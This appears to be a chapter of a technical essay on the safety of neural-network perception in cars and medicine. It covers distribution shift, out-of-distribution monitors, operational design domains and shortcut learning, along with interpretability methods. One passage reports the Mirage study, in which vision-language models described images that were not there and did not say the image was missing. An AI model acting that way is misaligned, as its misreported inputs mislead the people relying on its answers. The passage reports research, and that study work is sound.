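The bracket equals 1 if the network's label is wrong and 0 if it is right, and p(x) is the probability of x in the operational profile. If each image counts as one demand on the network, this error is also the network's probability of failure on demand. That measure comes from IEC 61508, an international standard for the safety of electronic systems.

Nobody can list all the images, but an engineer can sort them by condition and measure the error rate for each condition. The table gives invented error rates for a pedestrian detector in two cities. The manufacturer's test had the same mix of conditions as the first city.

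| Condition | Error rate | Share in first city | Adds to error | Share in second city | Adds to error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, day | 0.1% | 90% | 0.09% | 50% | 0.05% |
| Dry, night | 1% | 9% | 0.09% | 30% | 0.30% |
| Rain | 5% | 1% | 0.05% | 20% | 1.00% |
| Total | | | 0.23% | | 1.35% |

The detector passed its test with an error rate of 0.23 per cent, but its error rate in the second city is almost six times as high. Its weights are the same, and so is its error rate in each individual condition.

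Ordinary training encourages this pattern. The US National Academies' report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) notes that statistical learning tends to achieve a low overall error by accepting worse performance on rare cases. In the first city, halving the error rate on dry days would reduce the total by 0.045 percentage points, while halving it in rain would reduce it by only 0.025. Training that minimises average error therefore gains more from improving the detector on dry days, when its error rate is already fifty times lower.

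The manufacturer also has to decide what the profile should count. If most driving happens in daylight, a profile of driving time gives darkness little weight. But nearly three-quarters of fatal pedestrian crashes occur in darkness, according to *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, by Kidd and Spivey (2025) of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund. IIHS's *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes — but not in the dark* (2022) reports that cars with automatic braking for pedestrians had 27 per cent fewer pedestrian crashes than cars without it, but that there was no difference at night on roads without streetlights. The comparison covers whole cars and their drivers, so it does not show how far the network was responsible for the lack of difference at night, but the overall figure of 27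 per cent is clearly a poor guide to the darkest roads.

### Four ways a situation can be new

Only the mix of known conditions changed between the two cities. An engineer who learns the new mix can recalculate the overall error rate from the old error rate for each condition, without collecting any new images.

A network's test results no longer predict its error rate when the appearance of the images changes, because images that the tests never covered become common. *Strategy to Increase the Safety of a DNN-based Perception for HAD Systems* (Sämann, Schlicht and Hüger, 2020) gives the example of a network that learned from European-looking cities and is less accurate in Asia. A different lens or camera position also reduces accuracy. New clothing fashions or car models can shift the data even while the car stays within its operational design domain. Researchers often call such changes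 covariate shift. Simulated training images can also cause it if they don't look enough like real streets.

Sometimes the correct label for the same image changes. Suppose the car has a second network that predicts whether a person standing at the kerb is about to cross. In a city where drivers usually give way, people step out as the car approaches, but in another city, people who look exactly the same stay on the kerb. Training on more images from the first city would only reinforce the wrong prediction for the second. The manufacturer needs new labels that reflect how people behave in the second city, even for images it already has.

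The car may also meet objects that were not in the network's training data. A network whose only labels are pedestrian, cyclist and vehicle has no correct label for a horse, so any output is an error. *Inspect, Understand, Overcome* mentions carnivals and cycling competitions as events that may differ strongly from anything in the training data. The National Academies describe roads as an open world, where new kinds of object appear even if the car stays within its intended conditions.

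### Why the classical guarantees do not carry over

Statistical learning theory does offer guarantees, but only for the profile that supplied the data. Suppose testers draw n images independently from the profile p. With a probability of at least 1 − δ,

error under p ≤ error on the test images + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

For 10,000 images and δ = 0.05, the last term is 0.012, so the true error is at most 1.2 percentage points above the measured one. Bounds based on the training error add a term for the variety of functions the network could have learned, but they also assume that the training images come from p. The proofs work because an average over many independent draws from p settles near its true mean under p. Those draws contain almost no information about images that are common under another profile q but rare under p.

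A bound for q has to include the distance between the two profiles. A simple one is

error under q ≤ error under p + d(p, q)

where d is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two profiles give to any one set of images. For the two cities d is 0.4, because dry days make up 90 per cent of the images in one and 50 per cent in the other. The bound is therefore 40.23 per cent, which is true but useless when the actual error is 1.35 per cent. If a new lens leaves a faint trace in every image, no image from the new camera could have come from the old one. In that case d is 1, and the bound allows the network to be wrong every time. The inequality also assumes that the correct labels stay the same.

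According to the National Academies, the assumption that data come from a single unchanging distribution has produced algorithms and "elegant theory" that break down in real applications. They recommend dividing the task into scenarios and training a network to keep the risk low over a range of mixes of those scenarios. For the detector in the table, the highest error over all mixes is 5 per cent, which it would reach if it always rained. A manufacturer would have to quote that figure to guarantee performance for every mix. The National Academies warn that a network built for the worst mix may be so conservative that it performs poorly. The 5 per cent is also the least certain number in the table, because a test of 10,000 images with 1 per cent rain contains only 100 images of rain. With that many images, the error term in the first bound is 12 percentage points.

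### Changing one condition at a time

Mallak and Maalouf (2026), in *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, measured how changes in the driving environment affect networks that turn camera images into steering and throttle. They used VISTA, a driving simulator that builds its scenes from recordings of real drives, and classified environments by scene (country or city), season, weather, time of day, and whether the other road users were cars or animals. They trained most of the networks on 14 recordings of country roads on dry summer days, then changed one, two or three of these conditions. They ran 100 episodes in each environment, each lasting less than seven seconds.

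Moving from the country to the city reduced success by 31 per cent on average, and so did moving from day to night. Replacing cars with animals reduced it by 10 per cent, and moderate rain reduced it by 7 per cent. The effect of two changes together was not the sum of their separate effects. Moving to the city and to night together reduced success by 29 per cent, slightly less than either change alone, while moving from spring to summer and from day to night together reduced it by 81 per cent. The two combinations are not strictly comparable, because the second had to be tested on a network trained in spring, which was generally weaker in unfamiliar conditions. But the result is still evidence against testing each condition separately and adding up the losses.

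A network may perform worse at night because night is harder. The *Safety Framework* separates out the error that no classifier could avoid, which it calls the Bayes error. This error is above zero when, for instance, darkness hides so much that people label the same image differently. Mallak and Maalouf's results suggest that unfamiliar conditions can lower performance even when they aren't harder, because success fell by 67 per cent when conditions changed from night to day, where the road is easier to see.

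*ControlledShifts* (2026) includes a similar check. It tests networks that predict how road users will move, using about 45,000 scenarios recorded by Waymo, a driverless car company. One benchmark has no shift between the training and test scenarios and serves as a baseline. In each of the other benchmarks, the test scenarios differ from the training scenarios in a chosen way. The paper trains each network only once per benchmark, so small differences between benchmarks may be due to chance.

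### Do large pretrained models close the gap?

Engineers can start from a model already trained on a very large collection of images, often from the web, instead of training a network from scratch. CLIP learned to match images with their captions, DINO learned from images without labels, and BLIP-2 connects an image network to a language model. Mallak and Maalouf kept these models fixed and trained only a small driving network on their outputs.

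| Network | Average success in unfamiliar conditions | Time per image |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network from scratch | 40.4% | about 7 ms |
| Vision transformer from scratch | 57.2% | 17 ms |
| Vision transformer with DINO | 84.0% | about 40 ms |
| Vision transformer with CLIP | 86.4% | about 67 ms |
| Vision transformer with BLIP-2 | 88.5% | 2,355 ms |

The gain is large, and it held up when three conditions changed at once. The three pretrained versions stayed above 85 per cent, while all the others fell below 50. The drawback is processing time. A camera that takes thirty images a second leaves 33 milliseconds to process each one, but a car at 50 km/h travels about 33 metres while BLIP-2 processes a single image. A faster processor would help, but a car also has other networks to run.

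A network may pass the usual tests partly because it has seen similar data in training. *LAION-C* (2025) notes that web images already contain most of the corruptions in the older ImageNet tests, such as blur, so a high score no longer shows that a model can handle something new. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) cites earlier work in which CLIP became less robust to unfamiliar data after researchers retrained it on a cleaner collection. It also found that after further training on ImageNet, CLIP got worse on datasets that differed more from ImageNet. Adapting such a model to one's own recordings could carry a similar risk.

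Familiarity is unlikely to be the whole explanation. *LAION-C* replaced the familiar distortions with new ones, and the best models matched or beat the best human observers on them. If a model works in rain, it may not matter to a manufacturer whether it generalises to rain or has simply seen a lot of it, but the difference does matter for conditions that are rare on the web, such as the view through an unusual lens. Pretrained models have narrowed the gap considerably, but a high average score is weak evidence of how a model will perform in rare conditions.

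### Recognising an unfamiliar input

If a network cannot be reliable everywhere, a runtime monitor might at least flag unfamiliar inputs. Researchers call this out-of-distribution detection. The monitor computes a score for each input and compares it with a threshold. Most methods take the score from the network itself.

The simplest monitor uses the softmax, which turns the output values into probabilities by taking the exponential of each value and dividing it by the sum of the exponentials. If the largest probability is low, the monitor treats the image as unfamiliar. Suppose one image gives output values of 4, 1 and 0, and another gives 2, −1 and −2. The largest probability is 0.94 for both, because the softmax depends only on the differences between the values. The energy score instead uses the logarithm of the sum, which is 4.07 for the first image and 2.07 for the second, so it can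 flag the second image for its lower outputs overall.

The Mahalanobis score measures how far an image's features, the values in the layer before the output, are from the nearest class average in the training data. This distance is measured relative to the features' normal spread. If one feature has a standard deviation of 1 and another has 0.1, a deviation of 1 counts as one standard deviation in the first and ten in the second.

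To compare methods, researchers often set the threshold so that the monitor accepts 95 per cent of familiar images, then count how many unfamiliar ones it also accepts. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) gives these shares for a ResNet-50 that learned from ImageNet:

| Score | Unfamiliar nature photographs accepted | Unfamiliar textures accepted | Average over three collections |
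|---|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax probability | 43% | 61% | 51% |
| Energy | 31% | 46% | 38% |
| Mahalanobis | 74% | 43% | 63% |

The energy score is much better than the Mahalanobis score on nature photographs and slightly worse on textures, so a manufacturer cannot choose the best score without knowing what kind of unfamiliar object its cars will meet.

These are all far shifts, where the new images differ greatly from the training classes. In a near shift the new classes resemble the known ones. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a standard set of tests, reports a difference in difficulty between the two for every detector, often a large one. The method in *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026), which uses models that link images with text, accepted 18 per cent of unfamiliar textures as familiar, but 61 per cent of the images in NINCO, a near-shift collection. In a test with tiny photographs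 of ten familiar classes, it accepted no handwritten digits but 37 per cent of photographs from other classes. A person in an unusual costume is probably closer to a near shift than to a far one.

Better features help a monitor reject unfamiliar images. In one test with closely related classes, *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) found that a monitor using DINOv2, a later version of DINO, accepted 17 per cent of unfamiliar images, compared with 30 per cent for one using CLIP. But *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (2025) points out that the "unfamiliar" classes in such tests often overlap with what CLIP has already seen, and recommends testing on specialised images, such as those from pathology or satellites.

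### Can a better score solve the problem?

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that a classifier cannot reliably tell when an input is unfamiliar. It learns features that separate its own classes, and those may not separate a new class from the old ones. They trained a small network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. The Mahalanobis score ranked a random dog as less familiar than a random image from the trained classes only 53.7 per cent of the time, barely better than chance, because training had never required the network to learn a feature that distinguishes dogs from cats.

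Scores based on the network's outputs have a different weakness, because they measure uncertainty about which known label is right. That uncertainty can be high for a familiar photograph containing several objects and low for an unfamiliar object. Across 14 ImageNet models, such scores accepted more than 60 per cent of unfamiliar images as familiar on average.

Li and colleagues also estimated the best result that any score could achieve with given features by training a separate classifier on both familiar and unfamiliar images. A real monitor would not have the unfamiliar images to train on. Even with the largest DINOv2 model, an error of more than 5 per cent remained on a difficult near shift, and the ordinary scores did worse. Measuring the disagreement between several networks does not remove the problem either. More familiar data reduces the uncertainty about the networks' weights and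 makes their predictions agree more, but unfamiliar objects can still appear.

Part of this criticism is too strict for emergency braking, where it matters more whether the detector is likely to be wrong than whether the image comes from a different distribution. An alarm for a crowded, ambiguous street may be useful even if the training data contained many such streets. But confident mistakes remain a serious problem, because they set off no alarm when one is most needed. A monitor that scores only the regions the detector marks will also miss any pedestrian the detector fails to mark.

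Some methods train the network to be uncertain about a collection of unrelated images. Li and colleagues found that this improved most detection results but reduced accuracy by more than 10 per cent on familiar classes whose appearance had changed. A manufacturer would want the detector to find people in the rain, so better warnings about unfamiliar inputs may not justify making it worse at this.

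Measuring a monitor's quality before release is also difficult. Once engineers have collected examples of a new object, they will usually want to train the network on them, and the object is then no longer new to it. The National Academies suggest holding some examples back for testing, but add that this works only if they represent the novelties the system will meet later, which nobody can check in advance.

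### A false alarm rate of 1 per cent

Suppose the monitor checks ten frames a second and gives a false alarm on 1 per cent of familiar frames. It would then give one false alarm every ten seconds on average, or 360 an hour. The threshold in the published comparisons rejects 5 per cent of familiar images, which would produce 1,800 an hour. To give only one false alarm in ten hours of driving, the monitor would need a rate of about 1 in 360,000 frames.

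Most of the alarms would also be false. If one frame in 10,000 is unfamiliar, an hour of driving contains about four such frames. A monitor that detects 80 per cent of them raises about three correct alarms alongside the 360 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is correct.

Waiting for three alarms in a row would reduce false alarms, but how much depends on whether they are independent from frame to frame. If they were, there would be one in a million sequences, or about one every 28 hours. But successive frames look much alike, and a shadow that triggers one false alarm will probably trigger the next, so waiting would remove far fewer. Waiting would also delay the response by 0.2 seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels almost three metres. How many false alarms are tolerable depends on what the car does after an alarm, since slowing down slightly is less disruptive than handing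 control to the driver.

### Restricting where the system operates

Engineers can also keep the system out of situations it cannot handle. They define an operational design domain, collect evidence within it and prevent the system from operating outside it. This removes inputs from the sum in the formula. If the detector in the second city switches off in rain, its error falls from 1.35 per cent on all images to 0.35/0.80, or 0.44 per cent, on the remaining 80 per cent.

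Whether switching a system off makes people safer depends on what replaces it. A driverless car can stay parked when it rains. But when emergency braking switches off, the driver is still on the road, without a detector that was right on 95 per cent of rainy images. Switching it off lowers the manufacturer's error rate but may leave pedestrians worse off, unless false braking in the rain does more harm than the detector prevents.

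The car also has to detect when it is leaving the domain. The National Academies give the example of a system for motorways in daylight and good weather, which might use satellite positioning to locate itself and a camera to check for fog or rain. If that check relies on a learned component, it will also make errors. In the second city, a check that misses a tenth of the rainy images raises the error from 0.44 to 0.55 per cent. Engineers can train the check on examples from all around the edge of the domain. They can also make it stricter, but it will then produce more false alarms. These errors are a reason to prefer limits that engineers can enforce with a clock, a map or a simple rain sensor.

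Road engineers usually describe a domain through scenarios, such as turning right across a crosswalk at night. In *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues (2023) propose a method for aviation that starts from the data instead. They set out the dimensions for stating a domain's parameters explicitly, and sort the data a learned component can encounter in operation into categories. This method is easier to apply to a network with a few measured inputs, such as height and speed, because an engineer can state a range for each. A camera image has no such short list of parameters.

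### When the stated conditions miss the failure

A description such as "city streets, day or night, up to 60 km/h" uses categories that people find natural, but a network's failures may depend on quite different ones. Kidd and Spivey tested three 2023 cars by driving them at 40 km/h towards an adult mannequin on a crosswalk at night. They varied the street lighting and dressed the mannequin in black, in white, in a reflective running jacket, or in black with reflective strips on its limbs and joints. Such strips help human drivers recognise a person from the way the body moves.

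The Honda CR-V never slowed for the mannequin in the jacket or the strips, although under streetlights it did slow for the mannequin in plain black. The Mazda CX-5 slowed by 84 per cent on average for plain black clothes under the brightest lighting, but never braked for the strips. The Subaru Forester stopped in time in all but one of its 53 trials. Each combination had at most three trials, and the cars' software is not public, so the cause remains uncertain. Kidd and Spivey suggest that the strips may have broken up the outline of a human body. All these trials fit the written description, and most people would not have thought to exclude pedestrians in reflective clothing.

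In Mallak and Maalouf's simulator tests, a BLIP-2 network trained only on dry country roads in summer scored 60.6 per cent in the city on dry summer days, but 80.7 per cent there in rain and 84.8 per cent at night. A manufacturer that ranked the conditions by how difficult they are for people would have restricted the wrong ones. The recordings behind these environments may also differ in ways that the stated conditions leave out, such as the streets they show.

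Testers can add the missing condition to the list, but they can add only conditions that someone has thought of, and the number of combinations grows quickly. Kidd and Spivey recommend that testing organisations vary the clothing of their mannequins, and the Subaru's results suggest that a system can cope with reflective strips. Mallak and Maalouf's five factors already allow 96 combinations, and four outfits would raise that to 384. Engineers cannot safely test each factor alone, because the combined effect of several factors is not the sum of their separate effects.

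The National Academies similarly conclude that monitors and checks on the domain work only if the training data varies in every important way in which new inputs will differ, and nobody can confirm this before the system is in use. Written conditions are still necessary, because a driver can follow the instruction "do not use in snow" but not one about the features inside a network. For differences that the conditions miss, the National Academies recommend that the manufacturer continuously detect new situations in operation, collect data on them and retrain the network. This can fix a failure only after a car has encountered it, and only if an alarm, a complaint or a crash alerts the manufacturer.

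## How can a network be right for the wrong reason?

A manufacturer could predict some failures before any car encounters them if it knew which parts of an image determine the detector's output. An engineer who discovers that the detector relies on the white stripes of crosswalks can expect it to miss people elsewhere, and can check this before release. She needs methods other than an accuracy score to discover this, because the score doesn't measure which parts of the image the detector uses.

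### Wrong features and hidden workings

People use "lack of understanding" both for a network that relies on the wrong features and for one whose workings nobody can follow. Only the first is understanding risk, and either can occur without the other. A hand-written rule that reports a pedestrian whenever an image contains white stripes is easy to follow, but it relies on the wrong feature and would be deadly on most roads. A network that nobody can interpret may still rely on the right features.

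Opacity still matters because it can hide a reliance on the wrong features. Hartmann and Richter (2023) point out in *Transgressing the boundaries* that a network may predict well even though nobody understands how, and that its weaknesses may then go unnoticed. Explaining a network can reveal such weaknesses but does not repair them. Once the engineers know about the stripes, they still have to change the data or the training.

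### Why training rewards shortcuts

Training reduces a network's error, which depends on the labels it outputs and not on the features it used to choose them. Suppose a network is trained to detect people, and 95 per cent of its training images show either a person on a crosswalk or an empty scene without one. A network that uses only the background will be right on 95 per cent of these images and 95 per cent of test images from the same collection. If the pattern is reversed, so that most crosswalks are empty and most people are elsewhere, it will be right on only 5 per cent.

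One might expect the network to use the person as well as the stripes, but that depends on which cue is more reliable in the training data. Say that a human outline gives the right label in only 90 per cent of the images, because darkness or a parked car sometimes hides it. Half the images contain a pedestrian, and the two cues make their errors independently. When an image has stripes but no visible outline, the probability of a pedestrian is

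(0.95 × 0.10) / (0.95 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.90) = 0.68

The most accurate rule for this collection therefore predicts "pedestrian". For an outline without stripes, the probability of a pedestrian is 0.32, so the rule predicts "no pedestrian", even though a child between two parked cars looks like this. If the outline were right in 98 per cent of the images, the best rule would follow the outline instead. A network is most likely to learn a shortcut when the real evidence is weak, for example in dark or distant scenes.

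*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) demonstrated this with a small network that had to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars were always at the top right or bottom left and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new images with the same layout but fell to chance when the positions changed. Shape, position and the number of white pixels all gave the right labels, so the training data did not favour shape over the other two. The network's design also matters, because a convolutional network, which applies the same weights at every position, could not have relied on position in this way.

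Animals learn shortcuts too. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that found their way through a maze by smelling the paint. The rats had seemed to be telling apart subtle colours, which was surprising because rats have poor colour vision.

### Classifiers that recognised the hospital

Much of the evidence about real shortcuts comes from medicine, where hospitals have released large collections of labelled X-rays. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. They measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a network scores a random image with the disease higher than a random image without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

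A network trained to detect pneumonia in images from Mount Sinai Hospital and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those two sources, but 0.815 on images from Indiana. About 34 per cent of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with 1 per cent of the NIH images. More than nine in ten of the images with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, compared with only a fifth of those without it. A rule that ignores the lungs and ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image has an AUC of 0.861. That rule cannot separate images from the same source, and the network's AUC was only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone.

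Zech and colleagues then trained a separate network to name the hospital, and it was right for over 99.9 per cent of the images from both sources. One cue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark the patient's left or right side. Covering the token would not have been enough, because when the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, the network could identify the hospital with at least 95 per cent certainty from any one of 36 regions on average.

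These results show that the network could have used the hospital as a shortcut. To test whether it would, Zech and colleagues built training collections from 20,000 patients each, which differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals. Three of the results were:

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai and NIH | AUC at the same hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% and 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
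| 9% and 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% and 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

As the hospital became a stronger predictor of the disease, the network did better in the internal test and worse elsewhere. Indiana had only 39 images with pneumonia, so the figures in the last column are imprecise, but two other collections in which most of the cases came from NIH showed the same pattern.

Early in the pandemic, several groups reported networks that detected COVID-19 in X-rays. Many of the groups had taken all their positive images from one source and all their negatives from another, so any difference between the sources predicted the label perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks in the same way and found that they lost half of their predictive performance at new hospitals.

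A shortcut can also be dangerous even if it works at every hospital. Doctors treat a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) by inserting a chest drain, so a drain in the image predicts the diagnosis almost anywhere. In a 2020 study by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues, a network had an AUC of 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without. Zech and colleagues warn that such a network might miss the condition in an emergency department, where patients haven't had a drain yet and most need a diagnosis.

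### Scoring the worst group

If engineers suspect a particular shortcut, they can divide the test images by label and by whether the shortcut is present, then report the accuracy on the worst group. If they suspect that a pedestrian detector relies on crosswalks, the four groups would be people on crosswalks, people elsewhere, empty crosswalks and other empty scenes.

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced Waterbirds, a benchmark that combines photographs of birds with separate backgrounds. In the training images, waterbirds usually appear on water and landbirds on land, and only 56 of the 4,795 images show a waterbird on land. A network with standard training classified 97.3 per cent of test images correctly on average, but only 60.0 per cent for the combination of bird type and background on which it did worst.

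Their remedy, group DRO, trains the network to reduce the error of the worst group instead of the average error. At first it raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds only to 76.9 per cent, and it made no difference on a second benchmark of celebrity photographs. The networks had fitted practically every training image, including the exceptions, so no group had much training error left to reduce. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped training early or penalised large weights, the networks could no longer fit every exception separately. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds then reached 86.0 per cent with early stopping and 84.6 per cent with the weight penalty, while average accuracy fell by one to four points compared with standard training.

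Group DRO needs a group label for every training image, so someone must already have identified the shortcut. Another method, JTT, needs group labels only for the validation images that engineers use to choose settings. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) reports accuracy on the worst group of Waterbirds as 86.7 per cent for JTT and 91.4 per cent for group DRO.

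Even a high worst-group score may not hold if the images within a group change. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the mix of species within the smallest groups of Waterbirds, and the worst-group accuracy of one of the best methods dropped by about 34.7 per cent. If a manufacturer's images of people away from crosswalks all showed adults standing still, a good score for that group would be weak evidence that the network could detect running children.

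### Shortcuts in current models

Vision-language models, which answer questions about images, still have this problem. They learn from far more varied data than the networks in these older studies, but objects in that data still tend to appear in their usual surroundings. *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2025) found that the accuracy of CLIP, which matches images with captions, correlates strongly with how often the concepts in an image occur together in CLIP's training data.

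*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) collected 124 kinds of misleading association from real images, added ten artificial examples of each, and tested 15 models on the resulting multiple-choice questions. The best model scored 37.1 per cent. The questions are hard by design because they started from errors made by GPT-4o, a leading model of 2024, so the score does not measure how often models fail in ordinary use. Further training on artificial examples raised accuracy to 78.40 per cent, including on kinds of association absent from the training examples. This is encouraging because a manufacturer cannot list every misleading association in advance.

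A vision-language model may also answer without using the image. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) removed the images from six benchmarks and gave the questions to four leading models of 2025, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro. On average, the models kept 70 to 80 per cent of their original accuracy. They usually described an image anyway and based their answers on that description, without reporting that the image was missing. Asadi and colleagues also trained a small text-only model on the questions of a chest X-ray benchmark. On new questions from that benchmark, it outperformed all the leading models and exceeded the average radiologist by more than 10 per cent.

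The result is stronger evidence against the benchmarks than against the models. It shows that the wording of a question often reveals the answer, but a model that can guess without an image may still use the image when it has one. The percentages also include luck, since random guessing among four options scores 25 per cent, which is 42 per cent of an original accuracy of 60 per cent. The benchmark's failure still matters for a safety case, because a high score is no evidence that the model uses the image.

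It is also unclear whether the chest drain shortcut has disappeared. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In!*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) examined MedCLIP, a medical model related to CLIP. Its AUC for pneumothorax was 0.840 on images with drains and 0.812 without, a much smaller gap than in the 2020 study. The way its confidence developed from layer to layer still suggested a shortcut. But they inspected five images without pneumothorax that an automatic method had labelled "no drain", and three contained a drain, so neither the small gap nor the signs of a shortcut are firm evidence.

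### Attribution maps

An attribution map gives each pixel a number for its contribution to the output, usually shown as a coloured overlay. DeGrave and colleagues used a method called Expected Gradients. It compares the image x with a reference image x′ and gives pixel i the value

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × average slope of the output with respect to pixel i

where the average runs along the straight line from x′ to x. The method repeats this for many reference images and averages the results.

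The two-pixel network from the discussion of robustness shows why the reference matters. Its output is y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) + 0.1, and y is 0.5 for the image (0.6, 0.2). With a black image as the only reference, the first pixel gets 0.6 and the second −0.2, which add up to 0.4, the difference between the two outputs. With a white reference, the first pixel gets about −0.07 and the second about 1.47. The first map suggests that the network answered "pedestrian" because of the first pixel, and the second map suggests it was because of the second pixel. Both maps are correct, but the first explains why y is higher than for a black image, and the second explains why it is higher than for a white one. DeGrave and colleagues therefore averaged over many reference X-rays and confirmed that a different set of references gave similar maps.

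Their maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but often also the left and right markers, the edges of the image and the diaphragm. A map like this can show that a region influenced the output for one image, relative to the references, but not which property of the region mattered. If a map highlights a woman's legs and the crosswalk beneath them, an engineer can't tell from the map whether the detector would still find her on plain tarmac. Maps are also poorly suited to cues with no particular location. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* found that the sharpness and contrast of the whole image predicted the label in COVIDx, a public collection of COVID-19 X-rays.

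### Do the maps depend on the network?

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed a test that replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers, one layer after another, starting at the output. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that explains its decisions should change. Maps from plain gradients and from a method called Grad-CAM did change. Maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM barely changed when the upper layers became random. They still showed the outlines of the object, much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained network.

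This warning mattered because a map that outlines a pedestrian looks convincing whether or not the detector used her outline. Later papers questioned how much the test proves. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argued in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that some of the results came from the choice of tasks. For example, when a white digit is the only thing on a black background, many methods highlight the digit whatever the weights are.

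Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023) raised two further objections in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. Randomising from the output downwards leaves the lower layers intact at first, and nodes with large values there are still likely to affect the output strongly, so a correct map should change only partly. They also showed that noisy, uninformative maps can easily score well because they differ from one another.

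These replies make the test less useful for ranking methods, but they don't justify trusting a map that stays the same after the network loses what it learned. An engineer can reasonably distrust a method on a task where it clearly fails the test. Passing is very weak evidence for the method, so she still has to change the highlighted region and see whether the output changes.

### Editing the image

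A counterfactual edit changes one feature of an image and leaves the rest alone. DeGrave and colleagues swapped the left or right marker in a COVID-19 image with the marker in a negative image, then ran the network on both again. In their published example, the predicted odds of COVID-19 became about a million times higher for the negative image and about 280 times lower for the positive one. Any edit might disturb a network, so they also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the odds for the positive image as much as the marker swap did, and only four raised the odds for the negative image more.

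Someone had to think of the markers before editing them. To find candidates, DeGrave and colleagues trained generative networks to make negative X-rays look positive and positive ones look negative. The networks changed the lungs, as they should, but also the markers and borders. These changes show how the two collections differ, but a further check is needed to see whether the classifier uses those differences. *RoentMod* (2025) edits real chest X-rays in a similar way to expose shortcuts, and includes a study in which radiologists judged whether the edits were accurate.

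For the pedestrian detector, an engineer could paint out the stripes under a person, or paint out the person and keep the stripes. Suppose the average confidence scores are as follows:

| | Stripes | No stripes |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 0.92 | 0.41 |
| No person | 0.55 | 0.04 |

At a threshold of 0.50, this detector misses people on plain tarmac and reports people on empty crosswalks, so the same shortcut contributes to both hazards, failing to brake and braking unnecessarily.

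Edits give more direct evidence than the other methods that a cue causes the output. Their main weakness is that they can leave traces, such as a smudge where the stripes were, and the network may respond to those instead. Exchanging random patches only partly controls for this.

### Probing for a concept

A probe tests whether a network's inner layers contain information about something people have a name for, such as "crosswalk". An engineer collects images with and without crosswalks, runs the detector on them and records the values of the nodes in one layer. She then trains a simple classifier, usually a weighted sum, to predict from those values whether there is a crosswalk. If the classifier succeeds on new images, the layer contains that information in a form that a weighted sum can read out.

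The detector may still not use this information. If one node is active exactly when there are stripes, but every later weight on that node is zero, the probe will detect the stripes perfectly even though they have no effect on the output. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) makes the same distinction between encoding a cue and relying on it, and reports an experiment in which Zhang (2026) removed information about the hospital from the features of a model for tissue slides. A classifier's AUC for naming the hospital fell from 0.948 to 0.579, close to guessing, but the AUC for detecting disease fell only from 0.982 to 0.961. The features had clearly contained information about the hospital, but detecting the disease hardly required it.

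In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2018) used the probe's weights as a direction in the layer and measured how the output changes when the node values move slightly in that direction. If "pedestrian" scores rise whenever the values move towards "crosswalk", the output does depend on that direction. However, the direction may also represent things that appear alongside crosswalks in the engineer's images, such as traffic lights, so the choice of images matters.

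### Breaking activations into features

A probe can find only concepts that someone has thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder produces a list of candidates without being given any names. The method rests on the idea that a layer can represent more features than it has nodes, by giving each feature a combination of nodes instead of one of its own. It works roughly like this:

1. Engineers run the network on many images and record the node values in one layer, perhaps 1,000 numbers for each patch of an image.
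2. They train a second, small network to turn these into a longer list of, say, 16,000 numbers and then reconstruct the original 1,000. A penalty keeps nearly all of the 16,000 at zero for any one patch.
3. For each number on the long list, called a feature, they collect the patches where it is highest and look for what those have in common.
4. They set a feature to zero, pass the reconstructed values on through the network and measure how the output changes.

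Inspecting thousands of features in the third step is a lot of work, so *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) gives the task to an AI model. The model receives rows of chest X-rays with the active patches marked, and scores each feature from 0, for real evidence of pneumothorax, to 10, for something like a drain, a wire or the border of the image. This saves time, but the model may make mistakes, and *Mirage* is a reason to check that its scores depend on the images.

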